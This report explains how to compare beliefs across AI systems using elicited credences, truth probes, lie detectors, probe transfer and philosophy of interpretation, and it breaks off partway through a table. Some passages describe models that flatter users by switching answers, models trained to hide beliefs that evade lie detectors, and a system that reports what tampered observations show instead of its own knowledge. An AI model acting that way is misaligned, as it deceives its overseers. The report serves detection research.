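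B might be overstating its credence, or it might be reluctant to touch the dial. The second is realistic because models do not always adopt the aims they are given. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to revert to their own preferences when a user specified different ones. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can reverse the decision and tell B to raise the dial if the probability that the oven does *not* run hot is at least some threshold. If B's credence that the oven runs hot is really 0.6, B should raise the dial for thresholds up to 40%. If its credence is 0.8 and it is reluctant to act, it should stop raising the dial at some threshold below 20%.

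Evaluators without a reliable anchor can still compare how two systems rank a set of cases, since changing s and t never changes the order. If A and B rank 100 ovens identically, they agree about which ones are more likely to run hot. But A's credences might all be above 0.6 and B's all below 0.4, in which case A would believe that each oven runs hot and B would not believe that of any.

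## Reading and comparing internal activations

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can look for its beliefs there as well as in its answers. They usually use a truth probe. Each probe works on only one model, so comparing two systems also requires matching the concepts in one with those in the other.

### How to train a truth probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. To train a probe, researchers run statements labelled true or false through the model. For each statement, they record one layer's list, usually the one for the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They then look for weights for these numbers that separate the true statements from the false ones.

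Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the lists had only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (1.5, 1), the sum would be 2 and the probe would give a probability of about 0.88. We can picture w as an arrow, called a *truth direction*, in the space of possible activations. The probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

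The 0.88 measures only how confidently someone could guess the label from the activations, not the model's credence, because training rewards the probe for matching the labels. Researchers often score probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

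### Finding a direction without labels

Labels limit training to questions whose answers the researchers already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided them by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
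2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. The aim is to remove the trace of the word itself.
4. Train a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p<sup>+</sup> and p<sup>−</sup>, make this loss as small as possible on average:

L = [p<sup>+</sup> − (1 − p<sup>−</sup>)]² + [min(p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>)]²

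The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. This term also makes the method unsuitable for measuring credences, as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* points out. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme values however unsure the model is.

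The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading made it more accurate. This made 50% the lowest possible score. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

The result for one model, UnifiedQA, was more suggestive. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model had apparently kept information that it no longer expressed. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so we can learn little about them from this test.

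### Probes that track something else

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* tested both kinds of probe on an early LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained with labels on affirmative sentences about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

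CCS did no better, with probes that achieved a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half the sentences in each group were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this.

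The difficulty goes beyond negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition that CCS relies on. For example, a probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" on every question that mentions an oven, and do the reverse on every other question. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs would not depend on which answer is true.

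Training with labels doesn't fully solve this problem, because researchers can only label settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely believed and easy to find in textbooks. If the probes on two models detect what most people believe, the probes will agree on every popular misconception even if one model rejects it, which could mislead an evaluator comparing the models.

### Separating truth from negation

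Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated sentences by finding two truth directions instead of one. They approximate the activations for statement j on topic i as:

h<sub>ij</sub> ≈ μ<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>ij</sub>t<sub>G</sub> + τ<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>i</sub>t<sub>P</sub>

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the average for the topic, τ<sub>ij</sub> is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p<sub>i</sub> is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The *general truth direction*, t<sub>G</sub>, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The *polarity-sensitive direction*, t<sub>P</sub>, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

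In affirmative sentences, true and false statements therefore differ along t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>, and a probe trained only on such sentences will learn roughly that direction. In negated sentences, they differ along t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>. If t<sub>G</sub> and t<sub>P</sub> are at right angles, how well the probe works on negated sentences depends on:

(t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>) · (t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>) = |t<sub>G</sub>|² − |t<sub>P</sub>|²

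The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t<sub>G</sub> is longer than t<sub>P</sub>, and backwards if t<sub>P</sub> is longer. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences. Their classifier was 94% accurate, both on plain facts and on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. They fitted the directions to each model separately, so the similarity suggests that the models represent truth in a similar way, but not that they represent the same claims as true.

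Poulis and colleagues then trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t<sub>P</sub> accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t<sub>G</sub> for about 10%. Around that depth, a probe trained on affirmative sentences almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, as the formula predicts. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each direction accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, t<sub>G</sub> dominated, and probes trained on affirmative sentences also worked on negated ones. This suggests that using a later layer can be enough to fix the problem, but it doesn't explain the failures in the older LLaMA model, which occurred at layers 52, 56 and 60 out of 60.

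The right layer to probe also depends on the task. Truth became detectable at later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as how many cities on a list are in Germany. An evaluator who probes two models at the same layer might therefore measure one of them before it has computed the answer. Telling a model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed its truth direction.

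### From plain facts to lies

A probe that works on facts may still fail to detect insincerity. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But these probes were barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. The researchers collected these answers by asking a question, asking it again after a user with claimed expertise had stated a view, and keeping the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them.

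Ying and colleagues treat each switch as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model's belief may sometimes have changed, and a probe would then be right not to detect a lie. The jointly trained probe's success shows that the activations differ when the model switches, but not that insincerity causes the difference.

They propose that models contain many truth directions, ranging from general ones to ones that work only for a single kind of statement. Shifting the activations along a specific direction increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while shifting them along a general direction made its performance slightly worse. Neither kind of direction clearly meets all the criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief. The model may not use the general direction, which is uniform across subjects, and the specific directions, which it seems to use, are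 not uniform.

Probes also have difficulty with role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, particularly when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. On ordinary lies told in response to a prompt, the detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities was much less accurate. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did better, with an accuracy of 0.82 (averaged over lies and honest answers), though this was partly because Cooney had used the same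 kind of reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. This is also a reason for caution when using probes to check whether a model accepts an implanted fact.

### Changing what counts as "not true"

Some statements are neither true nor false of the real world. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true only within a cartoon, and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is about places that researchers made up. The way researchers label such statements when training a probe might affect how it classifies ordinary factual statements. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this on 16 open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*.

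They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled a group of fictional or made-up statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and checked whether it still accepted the real facts. An expanded version of the study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), uses 21 models and reports a retraction rate:

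ρ = (true statements accepted only by the first probe) ÷ (all true statements accepted by the first probe)

If the first probe accepts 1,000 true statements and the second rejects 30 of them, the retraction rate is 3%. In the 16-model version, made-up statements moved the boundary between true and not true furthest, especially for word definitions. Statements from well-known fiction formed a tighter cluster and moved the boundary less. In the expanded version, median retraction rates were below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. With rates this low, whether the fictional or made-up group had the higher rate varied by subject.

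The expanded version also tested the models' answers. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the relabelled statements into a prompt and then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The effects were much larger:

| Statements in the prompt | Median retraction rate, city locations | Median retraction rate, word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up | 51% to 53% | 49% to 67% |
| Fictional | 17% to 27% | 29% to 34% |

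The two tests measure different things. Relabelling changes the probe but leaves the model and its activations unchanged, so a low rate means the probe's classifications don't depend much on the choice of labels. The prompt changes the model's input. After reading 100 sentences about made-up places, a model might reasonably treat the next question as being about a made-up world too and answer "neither", which the study counts as a retraction. The high rates are therefore weak evidence that the models' beliefs about real cities are fragile.

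Some retractions also involved ambiguous names, such as Lima, the name of cities in both Peru and Ohio. A model that stops accepting that Lima is in the United States might now take the statement to be about a different city.

A truth probe can't detect such a switch, because it only separates true from false. A more flexible approach is to pass the activations to a second language model, which describes them in words. The main risk is that the description comes from the second model's own knowledge. For instance, the second model might report that the first accepts 350°F for a cake because 350°F is the usual figure. To check for this, an evaluator can use activations from a model that accepts 450°F. If the description still gives 350°F, it isn't evidence about the first model.

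### Transferring a probe to another model

An evaluator can't directly apply a probe trained on model A to model B. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each position in a layer and Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Even if the sizes match, the tenth activation in one model has no particular relation to the tenth in the other, since separately trained models can store the same information along different directions.

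The evaluator first needs a map between the two spaces. The simplest is a table of weights, M, that turns B's activations for a sentence into an estimate of A's activations for the same sentence. To find it, the evaluator runs many sentences s through both models and chooses the M that minimises the total squared error:

Σ<sub>s</sub> |M h<sub>B</sub>(s) − h<sub>A</sub>(s)|²

If the activations have already had their averages subtracted, the transferred probe is σ(w · M h<sub>B</sub>).

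The sentences used to fit M can hide a disagreement between A and B. Suppose A accepts that cakes bake at 350°F and B accepts that they bake at 450°F. If the sentences include "cakes bake at 450°F", M may learn to turn B's activations for a claim B accepts into A's activations for a claim A rejects. The transferred probe would then wrongly indicate that B rejects the claim too. The evaluator should therefore leave disputed claims out when fitting M, and check the transferred probe on settled facts before using it on anything else.

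A successful transfer would be evidence that truth relates in a similar way to the other things each model represents. The same procedure should fail when the evaluator replaces w with a random direction or B with an untrained network. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the right map might not be linear or might connect different layers.

Transferred probes can also test the third premise in the inference from "same answer" to "same belief", which is that both systems understand the same claim. Suppose A and B both answer 350°F, and the evaluator wants to check whether they have the same kind of oven in mind. The evaluator trains a probe on A to distinguish text about conventional ovens from text about fan ovens, transfers it to B, and confirms that it works on B for sentences that name the oven. The evaluator then applies the probe to both models as they process the original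 question. If it indicates a conventional oven for A and a fan oven for B, the matching answers don't express a shared belief.

Researchers can instead train a separate probe on each model and compare the probes' outputs. This requires no map between the models' activations, but both probes learn from the same labels, so their outputs may match partly because of how the researchers labelled the data.

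### Whether models converge on one representation

A map between two models is more likely to exist if separately trained models represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, whether they learn from text, images, video or audio. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Bürger and colleagues cite the similar truth directions in different model families as support for it.

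Researchers can test the hypothesis without a map by comparing relations within each model, for example by checking whether "cake" is closer to "bread" than to "car" in both. But *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, found that the usual similarity scores are biased. Even two random networks that have never seen any data score above zero. Scores can also rise as models get larger, even if the models have no more structure in common. Part of the reason is that in spaces with thousands of dimensions, many unrelated points are almost equally far apart.

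A simple correction shows how this bias could create the appearance of convergence. If s is the measured similarity and s<sub>0</sub> is the score that unrelated networks of the same size would get, the corrected score is:

(s − s<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 − s<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.40 when unrelated networks would score 0.25, and two large models score 0.60 when unrelated networks would score 0.50. The measured similarity is 50% higher for the large pair, but the corrected score is 0.20 for both pairs.

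The EPFL team developed its own correction and applied it to language, vision and video models. The corrected results no longer supported global convergence, in which the whole arrangement of concepts becomes more alike across models, but they still supported local convergence, since the same concepts tended to be close neighbours in different models. The team calls this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Aristotle's interest in relations and categories.

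Local convergence is better evidence of shared concepts than of shared beliefs. If "cake" is close to "oven" and "sponge" in both models, the models probably use the word in similar ways. But "cakes bake at 350°F" and "cakes bake at 450°F" may also be close neighbours because they are about the same subject, so models with matching neighbourhoods can accept conflicting claims. Local convergence also suggests that a map fitted to one subject may work better than a single map for all subjects.

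### When one system's concept can be expressed in another's

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of *natural latents* gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two systems' concepts. A *latent* is an unobserved quantity that a system uses to explain what it observes. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a set of observations X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> but explain them with different latents, Λ<sub>A</sub> and Λ<sub>B</sub>. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions.

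*Mediation* means that once the value of the latent is known, the observations provide no further information about each other:

P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> given Λ<sub>A</sub>) = P(X<sub>1</sub> given Λ<sub>A</sub>) × … × P(X<sub>n</sub> given Λ<sub>A</sub>)

*Redundancy* means that any one of the observations is enough to work out the latent:

Λ<sub>A</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = … = f<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>)

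Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same two or more observations. Then Λ<sub>A</sub> = g(Λ<sub>B</sub>) for some function g, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's.

For example, suppose Alice classifies ovens as fan or conventional. The first observation is the sound an oven makes, which is a loud or soft hum for a fan oven and ticking or silence for a conventional one. The second is the number displayed when someone selects the cake programme, which is 320 or 330 for a fan oven and 345 or 355 for a conventional one. Within each type, all four combinations of sound and number are equally likely, so the type mediates between the two observations. The type is also redundant, because either observation alone reveals it.

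Bob knows nothing about types and classifies ovens by model number. If one model number covered both types, then among ovens with that number, a hum would go with a low display and a tick with a high one. The model number would not explain this link, so it would not mediate. Each model number must therefore belong to only one type, and a table of each number's type translates Alice's concept into Bob's terms.

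The general proof works the same way. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) and f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) are independent because his latent mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. They are also always equal, because both give Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

A weaker form of the guarantee still holds when the conditions are only roughly met. If X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> share at most ε<sub>med</sub> bits of information once Bob's latent is known, and each leaves at most ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For example, if ε<sub>med</sub> is 0.02 and ε<sub>red</sub> is 0.04, the limit is 0.1 bits. The guarantee is less robust when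 the agents only roughly agree about the observations.

Many useful concepts are not natural latents. How hot an oven runs affects every cake baked in it, but a single cake gives only rough evidence of the temperature, so redundancy fails. Redundancy holds better if each observation is a batch of a hundred cakes.

These conditions can help establish that two systems share a concept, but they can't be used to find out whether the systems disagree about when it applies. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the sounds, and the sound determines the type of oven, so they must also assign the same probability to an oven having a fan. But they may still disagree about things the agreed observations don't cover, such as whether a cake in a fan oven needs 325°F. An evaluator could use the shared concept to make sure both are answering the same question about fan ovens.

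### A person who thinks in objects

Paul Christiano described a case in which a person and an AI system model the world differently. The person thinks in terms of solid objects, so it makes sense to ask how many are in a bag. The system represents the same scene as many small parts that can gradually join or separate. To answer the question as the person means it, the system needs a map c: S′ → S, where S′ is the set of possible states in its own model and S is the set in the person's. Here, c groups the parts into objects.

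The natural latent conditions guarantee part of such a map in easy cases. Suppose two photographs each show all three eggs on a tray. The number of eggs is redundant because either photograph reveals it. If the system's description of the small parts accounts for everything the photographs have in common, including the lighting, it mediates between them, so it must determine the number of eggs. The number doesn't mediate, because it doesn't account for the shared lighting, but the proof only requires the person's concept (the number) to be redundant and the system's (the description) to mediate.

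The guarantee no longer applies if the eggs are in a closed bag, because a photograph of the bag doesn't show how many there are. Nor does it apply if two biscuits have spread into one another in the oven and the photographs don't settle whether they are now one biscuit or still two. A translation might still exist in both cases. Even when the theorem guarantees a translation, the function g might be too complicated for anyone to find.

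Misleading observations are a more serious problem. Suppose someone has tampered with the camera so that an empty tray appears to hold three eggs. The system's model of the world distinguishes this from a tray with real eggs, but the person sees only the picture. Christiano worries that a system trained to match people's answers might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the picture, instead of translating its own knowledge into their terms. Predicting the person's conclusion could be simpler, and both methods give the same answers as long as the pictures are accurate.

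Natural latents don't solve this problem. Redundancy requires each photograph to determine the latent, so identical photographs must give the same value whether or not the eggs are real. The theorem can therefore guarantee a translation of "the picture shows three eggs" but not of "there are three eggs on the tray". Adding the tray's weight as another observation doesn't extend the guarantee to the second claim, because the photograph alone still wouldn't show whether the eggs were real. To find out which claim the system's answers express, an evaluator needs cases where the system has evidence of tampering that a person looking at the picture doesn't have.

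## How far background beliefs must be controlled

A model's answers depend on its other beliefs, just as what someone concludes from a photograph of three eggs depends on whether they trust the camera. Using answers to test for a shared belief therefore assumes that background beliefs don't lead models to give the same answer when they disagree about the claim, or different answers when they agree. But no evaluator can check everything a model believes. Some philosophers have argued that beliefs are too entangled to compare one at a time. Others think an evaluator can compare two systems on a single claim without checking most of their other beliefs.

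### Why one answer cannot fix one belief

The best-known case for entanglement comes from Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, who argued that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". Applied to a test of belief, the argument has four steps:

1. *A claim has testable consequences only together with other beliefs.* "Cakes need 350°F" does not imply that a cake will burn at a setting of 450°F unless the dial is accurate and the baker leaves the cake in for the usual time.

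2. *A failed prediction does not show which belief is wrong.* If H and K together imply Q, and Q is false, then H and K are not both true. A baker whose cake comes out perfectly at 450°F can give up the 350°F figure or conclude that the dial reads too high.

3. *A system's answers also depend on combinations of beliefs.* A model that accepts H may still reject Q because it doesn't accept K.

4. *The answer to Q alone therefore doesn't settle whether the model accepts H.*

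Quine went further, holding that a person can keep any statement "come what may" by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement, not even a law of logic, is immune to revision. If he is right, any set of answers about baking is compatible with a belief in 350°F, as long as the system's other beliefs are strange enough.

He also explained why people seldom go to such lengths. We prefer to disturb our other beliefs as little as possible, so some experiences would lead us to give up only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street and a few related ones. Evaluators can apply the same preference. If a model says that cakes burn at 450°F and writes 350°F into oven code, it is simpler to suppose that it believes 350°F is the right baking temperature than that it believes 450°F is right and holds several odd theories about ovens. This is a judgement about plausibility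 and doesn't follow from logic alone.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

The evaluator also has to work out what the system means by its words. Quine studied an extreme case, *radical translation*, in which a linguist meets speakers of an unknown language. Donald Davidson developed this into *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter tries to work out what a speaker believes and what their words mean at the same time.

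In the standard example, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how an interpreter would proceed. She first records that this speaker accepts the sentence when he can see a rabbit. After many such observations, she concludes that speakers of the language accept it when, and only when, they can see one. She then takes this as evidence that the sentence is true when a rabbit is visible to the speaker.

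The last step needs an assumption about belief, because the speaker would say the same thing if "gavagai" meant "cat" and he mistook every rabbit for a cat. Davidson described accepting a sentence as a "vector of two forces", the meaning of the words and the speaker's beliefs, and the interpreter observes only their combined effect.

Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs largely fit together logically, and that he believes what she would believe in his position. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, takes Davidson's work to show that the principle is not optional. On this view, an interpreter would have nothing to interpret if someone's sentences showed no consistency at all.

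Interpreting a model's answers charitably is risky because it can create the agreement that the test is meant to detect. Suppose a model says that a cake bakes at "180 degrees". A charitable evaluator who believes the right temperature is 350°F will assume the answer is in Celsius, since 180°C is 356°F, and will record a shared belief. If the answer was in Fahrenheit, the evaluator has missed a large disagreement. The evaluator could have checked by asking whether a pan of water would boil in an oven at 180 degrees, since it would at 180°C but not at 180°F.

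The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson sometimes described charity as maximising agreement, but calls this misleading. An interpreter should attribute a false belief when that is more reasonable given what she knows about the speaker. Evaluators can follow this advice by applying charity only to matters not under test. They can use answers about boiling water and body temperature to establish which temperature unit the model uses, and keep that unit when reading its answer about cakes, even if the result is absurd.

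An interpreter of an AI system can use evidence other than its behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's project with that of the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to derive a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. It proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI that starts from the computational facts, including a network's weights, activations and history. Two principles then connect an internal state to what it represents. Under the *information* principle, a state represents what it correlates with, and under the *use* principle, it represents what it leads the system to act on. According to the paper, few philosophers expect either principle to give a complete theory.

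Looking inside the model reduces the need for charity but doesn't remove it. Researchers who train a truth probe on labelled statements still make a form of Davidson's assumption, because they assume that the model mostly accepts the statements they have labelled true.

### Whether sharing one belief requires sharing all of them

A stronger form of holism would make the test impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* defines *meaning holism* as the view that a change in the meaning of any word changes the meaning of every other word. Many holists tie a word's meaning to all the beliefs a speaker would express with it. On that view, two systems that differed in any belief about ovens would mean different things by "oven". They could neither share a belief about ovens nor disagree about one, because they would never be considering the same claim.

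Quine's argument about evidence doesn't by itself show that systems with different beliefs mean different things by their words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holists must also assume that every difference in what determines a word's meaning changes the meaning. Without that assumption, two systems could have different beliefs about ovens and still mean the same thing by "oven", just as different pairs of numbers can add up to the same total.

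Some holists accept that there is no real difference between changing a meaning and changing a belief. Others replace "same meaning" with degrees of similarity. These are two of the three holist responses that Block (1998) lists in *Holism*. The appeal to similarity seems to presuppose what it is meant to explain. To establish that two systems share most of their beliefs about cakes, an evaluator must already assume that they mean the same by "flour" and "bake".

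The remaining response divides meaning into two factors. One is the role a sentence plays in a speaker's thinking, which varies from speaker to speaker. The other is the set of circumstances in which the sentence is true, which speakers can share. "This oven has a fan" is true of the same ovens whoever says it, even if only one speaker knows what the fan is for. Critics ask how the two factors are connected, but this report's definition of a claim needs only the second.

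The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami proposed a more local solution, in which only the beliefs that matter in a particular conversation fix what a word means there. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, you both need to know that sugar is sweet and what it looks like, but your other beliefs about sugar don't matter. One objection is that two speakers may treat different beliefs as relevant. Another is that when they disagree, the disputed belief is itself relevant. Bilgrami answers the second objection by counting only the beliefs both speakers accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such meanings are less useful for explaining behaviour, since people also act on the beliefs they dispute. This matters less to an evaluator, because the test measures the disputed belief separately.

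Local comparison also helps when two systems seem to disagree about almost everything, because the disagreements may all come from one difference. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* imagines two people's models of the world as computer programs that are identical except that one parameter is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other. The essay calls this kind of difference a *delta*, and it could lead the two people to different beliefs about many things. Similarly, two AI systems that disagree only about how a fan affects baking could recommend different settings for hundreds of recipes. To check for a delta, an evaluator can tell both systems to assume the fan has the same effect and see whether their other differences disappear.

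### Three systems and one indirect question

Probability makes the effect of background beliefs precise. Let H be the claim that a certain bakery's oven has a fan. A developer may have trained its model to give a standard answer about H, so the evaluator asks indirectly, by asking how likely Q is, where Q is the claim that the bakery's recipe card gives a setting below 340°F for sponge cake.

A system's credence in Q should follow the law of total probability:

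P(Q) = P(Q given H) × P(H) + P(Q given not-H) × (1 − P(H))

The two *conditionals*, P(Q given H) and P(Q given not-H), express what the system believes about the connection between ovens and recipe cards. Consider three systems:

| System | P(H) | P(Q given H) | P(Q given not-H) | P(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

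System A thinks the oven probably has a fan and knows that fan ovens need lower settings. System B is equally confident that the oven has a fan but thinks the bakery copied its card from a book, so the card is no evidence about the oven. System C thinks the oven is probably conventional and wrongly believes that fan ovens need higher settings.

A and B share the belief about the oven but answer differently. A and C give the same answer to two decimal places, although one thinks H is probably true and the other thinks it is probably false. An evaluator who compared only the answers would wrongly conclude that A and B disagree about the oven and that A and C agree.

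The evaluator can correct for this by solving the equation for P(H). Expanding the right-hand side and moving P(Q given not-H) to the left gives:

P(Q) − P(Q given not-H) = P(H) × [P(Q given H) − P(Q given not-H)]

Dividing by the bracket then gives:

P(H) = [P(Q) − P(Q given not-H)] ÷ [P(Q given H) − P(Q given not-H)]

For system A, this is (0.76 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.56 ÷ 0.7 = 0.8. For system C, it is (0.76 − 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.14 ÷ −0.7 = 0.2. The formula recovers both credences. For system B, it gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, because B would answer 0.5 whatever it believed about the oven. The evaluator therefore needs a different question for B.

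The formula works only with each system's own conditionals. An evaluator who used A's conditionals for every system would calculate a credence of 0.8 for C, whose actual credence is 0.2, and 0.43 for B, whose actual credence is 0.8.

Small measurement errors can also change the result a lot. For A, the denominator is 0.7, so an error of 0.05 in P(Q) changes the result by about 0.07. If the conditional probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the denominator would be 0.1 and the same error would change the result by 0.5. The test therefore works best with questions whose answers the system thinks depend heavily on H.

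When a system is confident that H is true, P(Q given H) needs to be measured more carefully than P(Q given not-H), because it has more effect on the system's answers. If the evaluator records A's P(Q given H) as 0.95 instead of 0.9, the estimate of P(H) falls from 0.80 to about 0.75. Recording P(Q given not-H) as 0.25 instead of 0.2 lowers the estimate only to about 0.78.

If the formula returns a result outside the range from 0 to 1, the system's three answers are incoherent in the way that Potash tested for. For example, the formula would return 1.07 for a system that had A's conditionals but gave Q a probability of 0.95. The evaluator could not treat that system's answers as products of a single credence.

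### Which background beliefs matter

The equation for P(Q) contains only three numbers, so a coherent system's other beliefs can affect its answer about Q only by changing one of them. Two systems can therefore disagree about the age of the universe, the history of baking and most facts about ovens without affecting the test. The evaluator needs to control only the conditionals that link the claim to the test questions. This rule makes Bilgrami's idea of a relevant belief more precise, although it assumes that each system answers sincerely and understands the question as the evaluator does.

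Which background beliefs the evaluator must control for depends on the question. For the card question, the evaluator needs to know what each system thinks fans do and whether it thinks the bakery wrote the card for this oven. For a question about noise, only beliefs about the link between fans and noise matter. When the evaluator asks about H directly, Q is the same claim as H, so the conditionals are 1 and 0 and the formula reduces to P(H) = P(Q). A direct question therefore needs no control for background beliefs, but it is also the one a developer is most likely to have trained the model to answer in a particular way.

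The rule doesn't cover the beliefs that led a system to its view of H, and an evaluator should usually leave those alone. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that answers questions using a station's measurements. The reporter then learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its training rewarded answers that were correct about the weather itself, a capable reporter will stop repeating the reading and rely on its prior expectations or the other measurements.

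Suppose two such reporters start with a credence of 0.6 that it is windy and receive the same reading of "no wind". One knows that the gauge has jammed and stays at 0.6. The other thinks that the gauge works and shows "no wind" on 5% of windy days and 95% of calm ones, so its credence falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.38), or about 0.07. The reporters now really disagree about the wind. Telling both that the gauge has jammed would restore agreement, but only by changing the belief that the evaluator set out to measure.

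### The regress objection

The conditional probabilities are beliefs too, and evaluators have to elicit them in the same imperfect ways. To measure P(Q given H), an evaluator might ask, "Suppose the oven has a fan. How likely is it that the card gives a setting below 340°F?" The answer depends on whether the system thinks the bakery wrote the card for this oven. Measuring that belief involves further beliefs, which would also have to be measured, with no natural stopping point.

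An evaluator can't determine P(H) just by asking more indirect questions. One question gives one equation with three unknowns: P(H) and the two conditional probabilities. Each further question adds one equation and two more conditionals, so n questions give n equations with 2n + 1 unknowns. The evaluator has to get the conditionals from another source.

A partial reply is to measure the conditionals separately for many questions that depend on different background beliefs, and then compare the resulting estimates of P(H). For system A, the results might be:

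| Indirect question | P(Q given H) | P(Q given not-H) | P(Q) | Estimate of P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the card give a setting below 340°F? | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
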